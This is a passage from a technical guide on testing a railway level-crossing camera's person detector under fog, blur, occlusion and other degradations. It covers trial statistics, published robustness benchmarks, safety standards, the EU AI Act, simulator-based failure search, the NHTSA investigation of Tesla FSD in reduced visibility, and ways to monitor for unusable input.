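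It is better to choose the right trial from the start. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) derives requirements for a camera that warns pilots of no-entry signs on the ground. The event that matters is the approach to one sign, during which the software has 12 images to confirm the sign. Pai calculates a miss rate per image from the tolerable rate of missed signs, assuming the images are independent. That assumption is optimistic, because sun glare on the sign would probably spoil all 12 images.

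### Scoring the 16 runs

At the crossing, one trial is one person's walk across the track, and a miss is a trial in which no report came in time to stop a train. The plan for the combined test allowed 500 images per run. In continuous video, 500 frames last 20 seconds and include only three complete walks. Three walks without a miss show only that the miss rate is below 63 percent.

Each run needs 59 walks without a miss to support the claim that the miss rate is below 5 percent. But the railway makes 16 such claims, each with up to a 5 percent chance of being wrong. The railway can divide that chance by 16, as Patel and Jung advise for safety arguments that rely on several results. Each run then needs 113 walks without a miss, or 156 with one miss.

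The railway can add the fog, rain and darkness to the same 113 clean recordings instead of recording 16 × 113 = 1,808 walks. The evidence still comes from only 113 walks, so any confidence interval for the combined results has to be computed by resampling walks, with all 16 versions of a walk kept together. *Modality Fault Lines* (2026), a test of models that handle several kinds of input, resamples the original examples in this way. The walks also need different people, clothes and days. If ten volunteers each cross eleven times without changing coats, a dark coat that the detector cannot see will cause eleven misses if one volunteer happens to wear it and none if nobody does.

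The average over the 16 runs is useful only for comparing detectors, because the mix of conditions is far from that in service. A quarter of the runs have a visibility of 50 m and a quarter have 1 lux of light. For each run, the railway should report the number of walks and misses and the upper limit on the miss rate, along with false alarms on video of the empty track.

The railway should repeat the worst run with new recordings before attributing its high miss rate to the condition tested. Even if the true miss rate were 2 percent in all 16 runs and misses in different runs were unrelated, the worst run would typically show about 5 misses in 113 walks, or 4.4 percent, by chance.

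### Signs of a flawed score

A detector that does much better on published corruptions than on new ones of similar strength has probably overfitted to the published ones. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) notes the same risk in training on ImageNet-C. The railway can check for this by adding an effect to the test that no supplier has seen, such as steam from its own locomotives.

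A steep drop in score under warping or rotation can come from a scoring program that moves the image but not the boxes that mark people. Detection tests often require the predicted box and the labelled box to share at least half of their combined area. Someone 80 m from the crossing camera is 8 pixels wide, so if the image shifts sideways by 5 pixels, a perfect detection shares only 3/13, or 23 percent, with the old label. The program then records both a miss and a false alarm. *AlbumentationsX* (Iglovikov, 2026) describes a software library that applies the same random change to an image and its labels. Testers should also draw the boxes on a sample of warped images and check them by eye.

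If scores barely change, or even improve, when the images get worse, that suggests the test does not depend on the images. Saxena and colleagues checked for this by also asking every question without its image. On their harder question set, Qwen3-VL-4B answered 31.5 percent of questions correctly with the images and 24.4 percent without them, and on average it did slightly better with damaged images than with clean ones. The equivalent check for the crossing is to score a detector that reports a person in every frame, which would come first in any test that counts only misses.

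Effects with a random element, such as the position of raindrops, can also produce a lucky result, and a supplier who reports only one version may have picked the best. *Modality Fault Lines* runs up to three random versions of each effect and reports the worst result as well as the mean.

Finally, a score may leave out the confidence threshold at which the software raises an alarm. Patel and Jung measured how well their detector's uncertainty separated correct from wrong detections across all thresholds. The result was about the same in clear weather (0.84) and in rain (0.86), where 1 is perfect. But with the threshold chosen in clear weather, the share of accepted detections that were wrong rose from 9 percent to 17 percent in rain. Choosing a new threshold for each condition would hide this problem, and in service it would work only if the system could tell that it was raining. The railway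 should therefore fix one threshold before the test and use it in all 16 runs.

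## What published evaluations and standards cover

Researchers have published test images, scores and software for many conditions on the crossing's list, so the railway does not have to build every test itself. The table shows which conditions each family of evaluations contains. "Covered" means that at least one test in the family scores the condition separately and includes it either at several strengths or in many real examples. "Partly" means that the tests use a single strength or a simplified version, or include only some of the conditions in the row. The grades are based on the better-known and more recent tests, so a smaller test may include a condition marked "absent".

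| Condition | Corruption benchmarks | Attack leaderboards | Face recognition tests | Driving data sets | Vision-language models and robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blur and noise | Covered | Absent | Partly | Partly | Covered |
| Darkness, overexposure and glare | Partly | Absent | Partly | Covered | Partly |
| Fog, rain and snow | Covered | Absent | Absent | Covered | Partly |
| Dirt on the lens | Partly | Absent | Absent | Partly | Partly |
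| Compression and processing faults | Covered | Absent | Partly | Absent | Partly |
| Lost or delayed frames | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Partly |
| Objects in front of the target | Partly | Absent | Partly | Covered | Covered |
| Distance | Partly | Absent | Covered | Covered | Partly |
| Camera angle | Partly | Absent | Covered | Partly | Covered |
| People who ignore the camera | Absent | Absent | Covered | Covered | Absent |
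| People who avoid the camera | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Small pixel changes made to cause errors | Absent | Covered | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Patterns, light or heat used to fool the camera | Absent | Partly | Partly | Absent | Absent |
| Several conditions at once | Partly | Absent | Partly | Partly | Partly |

The column for attack leaderboards is nearly empty because it counts only rankings under attack. RobustBench also ranks models on common corruptions, including those in ImageNet-C, but these rankings belong in the first column. Corruption benchmarks cover more of the conditions but overlap a good deal. *Larger is not Better* (Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues, 2023) lists eight corruption sets for image classifiers. Five include Gaussian noise, one includes low light, and none includes falling rain or an object in front of the target. One set, a sequel to ImageNet-C,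 adds ten effects, such as sparkles and a checkerboard, that its designers chose because they look unlike the original ones. These effects can reveal that a model has overfitted to ImageNet-C, but they will rarely appear in images from a crossing camera. Only one of the eight sets, Continuously Changing Corruptions, applies two effects at once.

A "covered" cell can still hide gaps, since KITTI contained only 26 percent of the hazards that experts had judged relevant to stereo vision.

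No family of published evaluations tests how systems handle people who avoid the camera. Software can add blur to existing photographs, but a test of avoidance needs volunteers who know where the camera is and have time to experiment. Ordinary footage cannot replace that test, because annotators label only the people they can see, so anyone who hides well is missing from the data. NIST left evasion out of its video tests, and pedestrians in driving data have no reason to hide from a passing car. The railway will therefore have to run this test itself.

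Lost and delayed frames are almost as neglected, mainly because most benchmarks consist of single photographs. COCO-Degradation does include faults in camera electronics, but it applies them to still images, which cannot show a delay.

Testing patterns, light and heat takes a lot of work because someone has to build the equipment and repeat each trial at several distances and in different light. ImageNet-Patch avoids this work by pasting patterns into image files, but this leaves out the printing, distance and lighting that weaken a real pattern. Tests of dirt are also simplified. The spatter effect in ImageNet-C's extra set puts its drops in new positions in each image, whereas real mud stays in place.

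### Vision-language models

Vision-language models take both images and text as input. VLM-RobustBench, by Saxena and colleagues, is the broadest corruption test of these models mentioned so far. Most of its 133 image changes did little harm.

The models are less robust when they have to find small things. In *Towards Generalizable Visually Grounded Exploration of Household Devices*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) built VGEBench, a test that uses 3D models of 968 devices, such as microwaves and coffee machines. The model sees one rendered view at a time and has no manual. Given an instruction, such as to turn on a lamp, it replies with an action and the coordinates of the point to press or turn. A program works out the result from the device's rules and reports it, so the model can correct itself within a limited number of steps.

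Zheng and colleagues then degraded the images for a random tenth of the tasks, about 1,500. The table shows the share of tasks that Gemini 3 Flash and Doubao-1.5, the best and second-best of the six models in the main test, each completed.

| Change to the images | Gemini 3 Flash | Doubao-1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.0% | 16.3% |
| JPEG compression, quality 50 | 53.3% | 16.9% |
| JPEG compression, quality 20 | 51.1% | 16.3% |
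| Gaussian blur, σ = 1 | 51.9% | 14.7% |
| Gaussian blur, σ = 3 | 40.9% | 10.3% |
| Gaussian blur, σ = 5 | 38.5% | 10.2% |
| Black patches over 10% of the image | 50.1% | 15.9% |
| Black patches over 25% | 50.7% | 17.2% |
| Black patches over 40% | 47.1% | 14.6% |

Gemini succeeded on 30 percent fewer tasks under the strongest blur and 15 percent fewer when 40 percent of the image was covered. With about 1,500 tasks, each score has a margin of error of up to 2.5 percentage points, so most of the smaller differences could be due to chance. Rewriting the instructions with a different language model changed Gemini's score on clean images by up to 1.8 points.

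Blur probably does so much damage here because the task depends on small parts. About two thirds of Gemini's errors in the main test came from pointing at the wrong part of the device or at no working part at all. Blur affects every button in the image, whereas randomly placed patches leave many untouched. Occlusion can still be a serious problem at the crossing, where the barrier always hides the same part of the body. The comparison also depends on the strengths of blur and occlusion chosen, because there is no common scale for matching an amount of blur to an amount of covering.

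Zheng and colleagues say that these effects cannot fully replace real observations. The rendered images show a device without a cluttered background, natural light or real objects blocking the view.

### Robots

Vision-language-action models turn camera images and a written instruction into robot arm movements. In *STRONG-VLA*, Xie, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested three of these models on simulated tasks from the LIBERO benchmark, with 12 kinds of change to the instructions and 16 to the images. The image changes fall into four groups: colour and noise, occlusion, geometric shifts, and noise that varies over time. The table gives the share of tasks completed before any robustness training. OpenVLA-OFT is OpenVLA with a different fine-tuning method.

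| Change to the images | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.3% | 96.5% | 89.8% |
| Random occlusion | 35.8% | 94.5% | 87.3% |
| Structured occlusion | 55.5% | 93.5% | 91.0% |
| Rotation | 43.5% | 95.3% | 82.3% |
| Sideways or vertical shift | 25.3% | 86.5% | 52.5% |
| Random crop | 5.3% | 82.5% | 72.8% |

Shifting or cropping the image harmed all three models' performance more than any of the occlusion tests did. A shift hides very little, but a robot arm that locates an object by its position in the image will reach for the wrong spot.

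The crossing software has the same weakness if it uses a person's position in the image to decide whether they are on the track. If the camera's bracket slips by one degree, the picture moves by about 23 pixels, which is 1.4 m at a distance of 80 m. The detector may still find everyone, but the software will place some people on the wrong side of the danger line. The railway should therefore test where the software places people as well as whether it finds them.

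Xie and colleagues also trained the models on degraded images and then again on clean ones. For OpenVLA, this raised the average score under the 12 image changes used in training from 47.0 to 51.3 percent. Under the four changes held out for testing, the average stayed at 68.6 percent after rounding. All four were kinds of noise, so the experiment does not show whether the training would help with an unfamiliar obstacle or camera angle.

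In the same paper, OpenVLA completed 65.5 percent of tasks under "Gaussian noise" in the main test but 0.8 percent in a comparison with other training methods, probably because the noise in the comparison was much stronger.

Xie and colleagues also tested their training on a real robot arm, using two tasks with ten attempts per condition. Under rotation, it raised successes from 3 to 6 on one task and from 8 to 10 on the other. On clean images, it lowered successes on the first task from 8 to 6. Differences this small could easily be due to chance. The real-robot trials did not include occlusion.

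Degradation can also make a system misjudge how things relate to each other. Ziaeetabar (2026), in *Trustworthy Visual Predicates for Robust Manipulation Understanding under Degradation*, studied software that interprets video of people handling objects. The software estimates simple relations, such as whether a hand touches a cup, and then uses them to identify the action. Severe degradation cut its accuracy in identifying actions from 0.89 to 0.58. Occlusion, dropped frames and errors in the detected objects did the most harm. Estimates of static spatial relations were fairly robust, but estimates of contact, grasping and releasing were fragile. Under moderate degradation, accuracy was 0.74 when the software gave less weight to uncertain relations and 0.64 when it did not.

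At the crossing, "on the track" is also a relation. It should be one of the more robust ones because it depends more on position than on fine details of contact, but the railway would have to measure this.

### A toolkit that models the camera

Most of these tests change a picture without reference to a particular camera. The Natural Robustness Toolkit, an open-source library that the software company Kitware develops with funding from the US Department of Defense, can work from a camera's specifications instead. The tester supplies a clean image and details such as the focal length, aperture, pixel size and distance to the scene, and the sensor model calculates what the camera would record. The toolkit can also simulate vibration and air turbulence.

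The railway could use a model like this to compare lenses before buying one. The clean image has to be sharper than the picture the railway wants to simulate, because a sensor model can remove detail but not restore it. This sensor model came from aerial imaging, so the railway should check its output against photographs from the 6 m mast.

### Road-vehicle standards and triggering conditions

The documents in the next table are the closest guides to what an evaluator of a safety camera should do, though none were written for level crossings.

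| Document | Subject | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448 | Road vehicles that work as built but are not good enough for the situation | Published in 2022; second edition in preparation |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | AI in road vehicles | Published |
| UL 4600 | Safety evaluation of autonomous products | Published |
| ISO/IEC 24029-2 | Proofs that a neural network is robust | Published; European version planned |
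| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Accuracy, robustness and security of high-risk AI | In force, but does not yet apply |
| prEN 18229 | Accuracy and robustness, in support of the AI Act | Draft |
| prEN 18281 | Evaluation of computer vision systems | Draft |

The central idea of ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), is the triggering condition. This is a specific condition in a scenario that exposes a weakness in the specification or the equipment's performance, setting off a system reaction that contributes to hazardous behaviour. In an example from ISO, a car's automatic emergency braking mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes. The triggering condition is whatever led to the mistake, and the weakness is the poor accuracy of the car's perception.

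If the crossing software misses a person 80 m away in fog with 100 m visibility, the fog is the triggering condition and the detector's inability to pick out low-contrast objects is the performance weakness. If the railway never specified what the software should do in fog, that omission is a weakness in the specification. The same fog would not be a triggering condition for a system that warns when it cannot detect people far enough away. A list of degradation modes is therefore a list of potential triggering conditions, and testing shows which of them are actual triggering conditions for a given system.

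ISO 21448 requires manufacturers to look for potential triggering conditions, evaluate the hazardous scenarios they know about and then search for unknown ones. They also set a validation target, such as a certain number of hours of test driving without hazardous behaviour, and choose the number themselves.

The standard gives only a few examples of image degradations, including a sensor blocked by ice, the optical properties of a windscreen, and a vibrating mounting that makes the sensor's output noisy. It also lists weather and electromagnetic interference among the possible causes of hazardous events. Czarnecki describes its example hazards as limited and says that the standard provides no systematic method for finding others. Wan (2025), in *Developing a Tool-Assisted Approach for Triggering Condition Analysis with ISO 21448 Compliance*, likewise finds that no mature method exists. Guide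 words are one way to search for them systematically.

The analysis is still possible without a settled method. The US road safety agency NHTSA applied an earlier version of the standard to a generic system that changes lanes and keeps a car centred on a motorway, and identified events that could trigger hazards.

ISO 21448 refers attacks on security vulnerabilities to ISO/SAE 21434 and excludes deliberate actions that clearly violate a system's intended use. A trespasser who stays behind the equipment cabinet fits neither standard well, because they exploit no security flaw and do not use the system at all. The table of tests also has no entry for avoidance. The railway should write this case into its own specification.

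ISO has registered a project for a second edition of ISO 21448, which will replace the 2022 text. An evaluator should therefore record which edition a supplier followed.

UL 4600 comes closer to a checklist. According to Czarnecki, it contains extensive lists of hazards for autonomous vehicles and guidance on judging whether a safety case (the structured argument that a system is safe) is complete. It mainly covers hazards in the system itself, so it does not fully catalogue road and weather conditions.

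ISO/PAS 8800 deals specifically with AI in vehicles. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) argues for applying AI standards together with ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. Its case studies concern components that an ISO 26262 analysis had rated "QM", meaning that ordinary quality management is enough. The paper finds that poor AI perception in them can still have critical safety consequences. A railway could make the same mistake by treating its camera as only an aid to the signaller, who may come to rely on it.

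### Formal proofs

Formal methods prove that a property holds for every condition in a defined range, while tests check only a sample of conditions. ISO/IEC 24029-2 explains how to choose, apply and manage formal methods, and CEN/CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI)* lists the standard's planned European version.

Detector B, the toy detector that needs a person to differ from the background by more than 10 grey levels, shows how a proof works. Fog reduces a difference of 40 levels to 40t, where t is the fraction of light that gets through, so the detector finds the person whenever t is above 0.25. At a visibility of 100 m, t = exp(−0.03d), which is above 0.25 at every distance d up to 46 m, so the railway would not need to test those distances separately.

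The proof holds only for fog that follows the formula, and real fog can be patchy. Proofs are also much harder for real detectors, which have millions of parameters. Formal methods suit conditions that a short formula can describe, such as a change in brightness, but nobody can write a formula for everything a trespasser might do.

### The EU AI Act and its draft standards

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and to maintain it throughout their life. They must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults in the system or its surroundings. Providers must also address adversarial examples and other attacks where appropriate. The article does not mention fog, blur, darkness or any other natural degradation, and it sets no minimum score.

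The article does not apply yet because an amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed the requirements for high-risk systems. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as biometrics and critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already fall under the safety laws in Annex I, such as lifts and medical devices. These dates are fixed, even if the supporting standards are late again.

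Which date, if either, would apply to the crossing camera is unclear. The critical infrastructure entry in Annex III covers safety components used in managing road traffic, which could include a camera at a level crossing. But the rail system is listed in Section B of Annex I, where most of the Act does not apply directly and the requirements have to come through the sector's own laws. The amendment moved machinery, which includes many industrial robots, to the same section. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, the European Commission must write the high-risk requirements into the machinery rules, and those requirements should apply by 2 August 2028.

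A high-risk system already in service when the rules start to apply falls under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards, although a separate rule covers systems intended for public authorities. A railway that installs its camera in 2026 might therefore never have to meet Article 15.

Harmonised standards are meant to give "appropriate" a concrete meaning. These are European standards that the Commission has cited in the EU's Official Journal, and a provider who follows one is legally presumed to meet the requirements it covers. The draft closest to Article 15 is prEN 18229. The Serbian standards body's listing, *prSRPS EN 18229-2* (ISS, 2025), puts accuracy and robustness together in Part 2. Comments on that part closed in January 2026. CEN/CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* lists accuracy as a separate Part 4, so the structure appears to have changed.

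The other relevant draft, prEN 18281, covers computer vision. According to CEN's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), it went out for formal comment in March 2026, is planned for publication in March 2027 and is not yet harmonised. It explains how to choose, carry out and interpret measurements of the quality of a system's results, but the summary in CEN/CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence* mentions no particular degradations. A supplier could follow such a standard and still measure accuracy only on clear days, so the railway should put its own list of conditions and severity levels in the purchase contract.

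## Finding conditions the list missed

A purchase contract can only name conditions that somebody thought of. However carefully the analysts worked, other conditions will occur while the crossing camera is in service, so the railway needs some idea of how the detector will behave in them.

### Tests the supplier has not seen

A held-out test uses conditions that the developers had no access to while building the system. The result is informative about unlisted conditions only if the held-out conditions differ from the familiar ones. In *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) examined how much this difference matters for data augmentation, in which developers add altered copies of images to the training set. In one experiment, they trained models on several kinds of alteration, none of them motion blur, and tested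 the models on motion-blurred pictures. Geometric alterations such as shifts helped considerably, while colour alterations did not help. The training program had laid shifted copies of a picture over one another, which looks much like blur.

To measure similarity, they calculated f(t), the average change that an alteration t makes to a network's internal representation of an image. The distance between a training scheme and a corruption c is

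min over a of ‖f(a) − f̄(c)‖

where a stands for each sampled training alteration and f̄(c) is the average of f over versions of the corruption. One close sample is enough to make the distance small. Mintun and colleagues compared 512 schemes, which are all the combinations of nine basic operations, on CIFAR-10 pictures. For 12 of the 15 standard corruptions, a smaller distance went with a lower error, with a rank correlation above 0.6.

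They then built new corruptions that were far from the old ones by this measure, including the sparkles and checkerboard from the sequel to ImageNet-C. Models trained for robustness did significantly worse on these, although some still beat ordinarily trained models. *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) still describes data augmentation as a dominant way to improve corruption robustness, so this caution also applies to current products.

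Keeping held-out conditions secret matters as much as choosing dissimilar ones. When Mintun and colleagues trained on a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur, the error on impulse noise stayed low until almost none of the training images contained it. A supplier that trains on a few examples of a held-out condition could therefore do well on it without making its system any more robust to unforeseen conditions.

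The railway should withhold whole groups of similar conditions from the supplier, because training a detector on Gaussian noise also prepares it for shot noise. Suppose the railway discloses most of its list but withholds dirt on the window and distorted geometry, both at strengths at which volunteers still find everyone. Suppose also that the detector misses 5 percent of people in the disclosed conditions and 14 percent in the withheld ones. The 14 percent figure better predicts the miss rate in a condition missing from the list, though it may still be too low, because the analysts did think of dirt and distortion. Once the supplier learns the details of those two groups and retrains the detector, they become ordinary test conditions, so the railway should keep other groups in reserve for the next version.

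The same problem affects defences against attacks. In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) built ImageNet-UA, a test that uses attacks not used in a model's training, four of them new. They found that the defences of the time, which most developers had tested only against small pixel changes, gave little robustness against these attacks. Similarly, Stimberg and colleagues later found that training on varied obfuscations prepared models for new ones, while training against small perturbations did not.

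For the crossing, people are better than software at finding attacks the list missed. The railway could tell ten volunteers what the system does, give each an afternoon and a small budget, and let them try to cross unseen by methods of their own. If none succeeds, the success rate among such people could still be as high as 26 percent (1 − 0.05^(1/10)), at 95 percent confidence. A success would be more useful, because it may reveal a condition to add to the list.

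### Letting software search for failures

Testers can try far more scenes in a simulator than they can set up on a closed track. They describe each scene by a few adjustable quantities and pick a score to minimise, such as the detector's confidence in a person who is plainly there. A search program then changes the quantities, renders the scene again and keeps the changes that lower the score.

Suppose the crossing's detector misses a person in a pale coat against wet stones that reflect a low sun. The failure occurs only when the person's distance, the brightness of the coat, the wetness of the ground and the height of the sun each lie within one particular tenth of their range. Only one scene in 10,000 meets all four conditions, so random sampling needs about 30,000 renders for a 95 percent chance of finding it. A search that tries ten values of one quantity, keeps the one that gives the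 lowest confidence and moves on to the next needs only 40 renders. This works only if each quantity lowers the confidence on its own. If the confidence stays high until all four conditions coincide, no drop in confidence guides the search, and it does no better than random sampling.

M3-Test found about 80 percent of the questions that could be made to fail while running only a sixteenth of the possible tests, by searching in an order learned from other models' failures. A railway replacing its detector could likewise start its search with the conditions that made the old detector fail.

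That search looked only for bad combinations of known effects, and a simulator cannot show anything its builders left out. Generative models can produce scenes that nobody specified, but someone then has to decide whether each scene could occur at the crossing, as well as check the labels as usual. The number of failing images is a poor measure of the number of problems. If 480 of 500 failures show pale coats on wet ground, they make one entry in the list. The failure rate in a search also doesn't predict the failure rate in service, because the search program was designed to find failures.

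### The Tesla investigation

A system can also reduce the harm from unlisted conditions by detecting when its visual input is unusable. An investigation of Tesla's driver assistance shows what can happen when this detection fails.

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) steers and brakes using cameras alone, under the driver's supervision. When Tesla began to drop radar in mid-2021, it introduced a "degradation detection system" meant to recognise poor camera visibility and warn the driver. In October 2024, the US road safety agency, NHTSA, opened an investigation after four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust. One of them killed a pedestrian, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024). The investigation covered about 2.4 million vehicles and examined whether FSD fails to react appropriately to reduced visibility.

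On 18 March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis of about 3.2 million vehicles, a step it must take before it can seek a recall. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) now describes the suspected defect more specifically, as a failure to detect that the system's view has degraded and to warn the driver appropriately. NHTSA had counted nine crashes by then and planned to analyse six more incidents. In the crashes it reviewed, the software did not recognise common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the impact.

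Tesla started work on an update to the warning system on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported a fatal crash from the previous November. According to Tesla's analysis, the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if the cars had been running it, and apparently would not have changed the other six. In March 2026 NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

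Nine crashes cannot give an error rate for the warning system, because a drive on which it warned in time usually leaves no crash report. In July 2026, NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) asked Tesla for figures that could give one: counts of true and false alarms, the threshold for an alert, and the time between an obscurity first appearing and the warning. It also asked which conditions the system cannot recognise, and why Tesla had changed the alert from red to yellow in 2024 and removed its chime.

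KSL's *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes* reports Tesla's position that drivers must pay attention and intervene if needed. In its first request, NHTSA had already questioned whether drivers knew they were responsible for choosing suitable conditions. But when someone posted that FSD struggled in fog, rain and direct sunlight, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, replied that it "can operate in all conditions", and NHTSA has asked Tesla whether this is accurate. According to NHTSA, Tesla also said in April 2025 that a method it calls direct photon counting eliminates the effect of glare. Even if it does, it would not solve the problem of fog or dust.

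NHTSA gave Tesla until 23 September to answer eight of the 24 questions (*Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01*, 2026). Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*, written after a crash in mid-October 2026, still listed the case as an engineering analysis and gave no outcome. It also mentions a driver's report that FSD failed to slow for a moving train at a railway crossing in fog.

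According to the same article, Tesla monitors the driver's attention with a cabin camera, but the owner's manual warns that this monitoring does not activate if sunglasses hide the eyes. Drivers are most likely to wear sunglasses in strong sun, when glare also impairs the road cameras. Strong sun can therefore weaken both the main system and the check on its human backup at the same time.

### Failing to notice as an entry on the list

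Failure to notice degradation is a separate mode and should have its own entries. Applying guide words to the visibility warning at the crossing produces three entries. "No" means fog hides the track and the system gives no warning. "Late" means the warning comes too late for the train to stop. "More" means the system warns so often that the signaller ignores it.

For every degraded trial, the tester should record whether the software found the person and whether it warned that it could not see. A miss with a timely warning is much less dangerous than a silent one. The crossing's detector missed 12 percent of people in fog with 115 m visibility. If the system warns on nine out of ten of those misses, the silent miss rate is 1.2 percent.

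Published methods for flagging bad input differ in what they can detect. The table shows results for four of them, all from studies described earlier. The figures measure different things, so they can't be used to rank the methods.

| Warning signal | Result | What it overlooks |
|---|---|---|
| Quality score for a single image (Drenkow and Unberath) | AUC of 0.48 to 0.60 for predicting a classifier's errors | Whether the damage affects the task |
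| Uncertainty of each detection (Patel and Jung) | With a fixed threshold, 9 percent of accepted detections were wrong in clear weather and 17 percent in rain | People the detector never reported |
| Disagreement between two distance cues (*Occlusion for Free*) | Picked out the more hidden of two pedestrians about 91 percent of the time | People hidden completely |
| Detector for infrared attacks on signs (Zimmer and colleagues) | F1 score of up to 99 percent | Other attacks, and weather |

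The narrowest method has the best score, and the only one meant for any kind of damage is barely better than guessing. The measure in the second row is attached to detections, so it provides no warning about a person the system fails to detect, which is a particular weakness for safety.

A monitor could also measure how far current images lie from clear ones in a network's internal representation. Mintun and colleagues suggest that their distance measure could help track changing input after deployment, but they did not test this. The measure predicted errors poorly for some corruptions, including brightness, so such a monitor might miss fading light.

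False alarms are a problem for every method because bad conditions are rare. Visibility at the crossing is below the detector's 155 m limit for 40 hours a year. A monitor that flags 95 percent of those hours and 2 percent of the remaining 8,720 would warn correctly for 38 hours and wrongly for 174, so about 82 percent of its warning time would be false. Raising the threshold or softening the alert would reduce the annoyance, but either could also leave the signaller unaware of real fog. NHTSA asked Tesla about this trade-off too, including any changes made to reduce false braking in poor visibility.

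Unlike a camera on a car, a fixed camera always sees the same scene, so the railway could put a board with black and white stripes 80 m away from it. If the stripes differ by 150 grey levels in clear air, fog with 155 m visibility reduces the difference to about 32 levels, since exp(−3 × 80/155) is 0.21. The system can warn whenever the difference falls below that, provided it corrects for changes in exposure. Defocus and darkness would also reduce the difference. Several boards would be needed to catch mud on different parts of the window, and a lamp that blinks on a known schedule would reveal frozen or delayed frames. None of this detects the motion blur of a cyclist, so the exposure time needs its own limit.

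### From incidents back to the list

Incidents in service show which conditions the analysts missed, as GOBI's recordings did for road hazards, but only if someone keeps usable records. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying crashes uniformly, and the agency believes this may have led to under-reporting. Outsiders have even less to learn from. Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* found that nearly all of the 55 documents on the investigation's page were redacted or contained redaction requests. Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024) asked NHTSA to keep the answers it had marked confidential permanently, including explanations of how FSD works in reduced visibility, because competitors could use them. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal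 crashes*, also raise concerns about redacted federal crash records.

The railway's contract should therefore give it access to incident data. The system should store the raw frames around every false alarm, every visibility warning and every near miss that a train driver reports. The railway also has to look for failures that trigger no alarm or warning, because the software logs nothing when it misses a person. Someone could review a few hours of randomly chosen footage each month, with extra hours from nights and bad weather.

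An analyst then labels each failure with a location, a parameter and a guide word. If the list already has that entry, the analyst checks whether the tests covered the strength at which the failure occurred. If not, the analyst adds the entry, makes test images for it and searches nearby conditions in the simulator. Each later version of the software has to pass the new test as well as the old ones.

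The log also gives an estimate of what is still missing. Suppose that after two years it holds 40 failures from 12 conditions, six of which have occurred only once. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next failure comes from a condition not yet in the log is the number of conditions seen once divided by the number of failures, here 6/40, or 15 percent. The list may already contain some of those conditions, so 15 percent is roughly an upper estimate of the chance that the next failure comes from a condition missing from both. The estimate assumes that failures are independent, so if five of the 40 came from the same foggy night, they should count as one, which raises the estimate to 6/36, or 17 percent. The figure should fall as the log grows, and a rise after a software update or a change of camera would suggest that the change introduced new failures.
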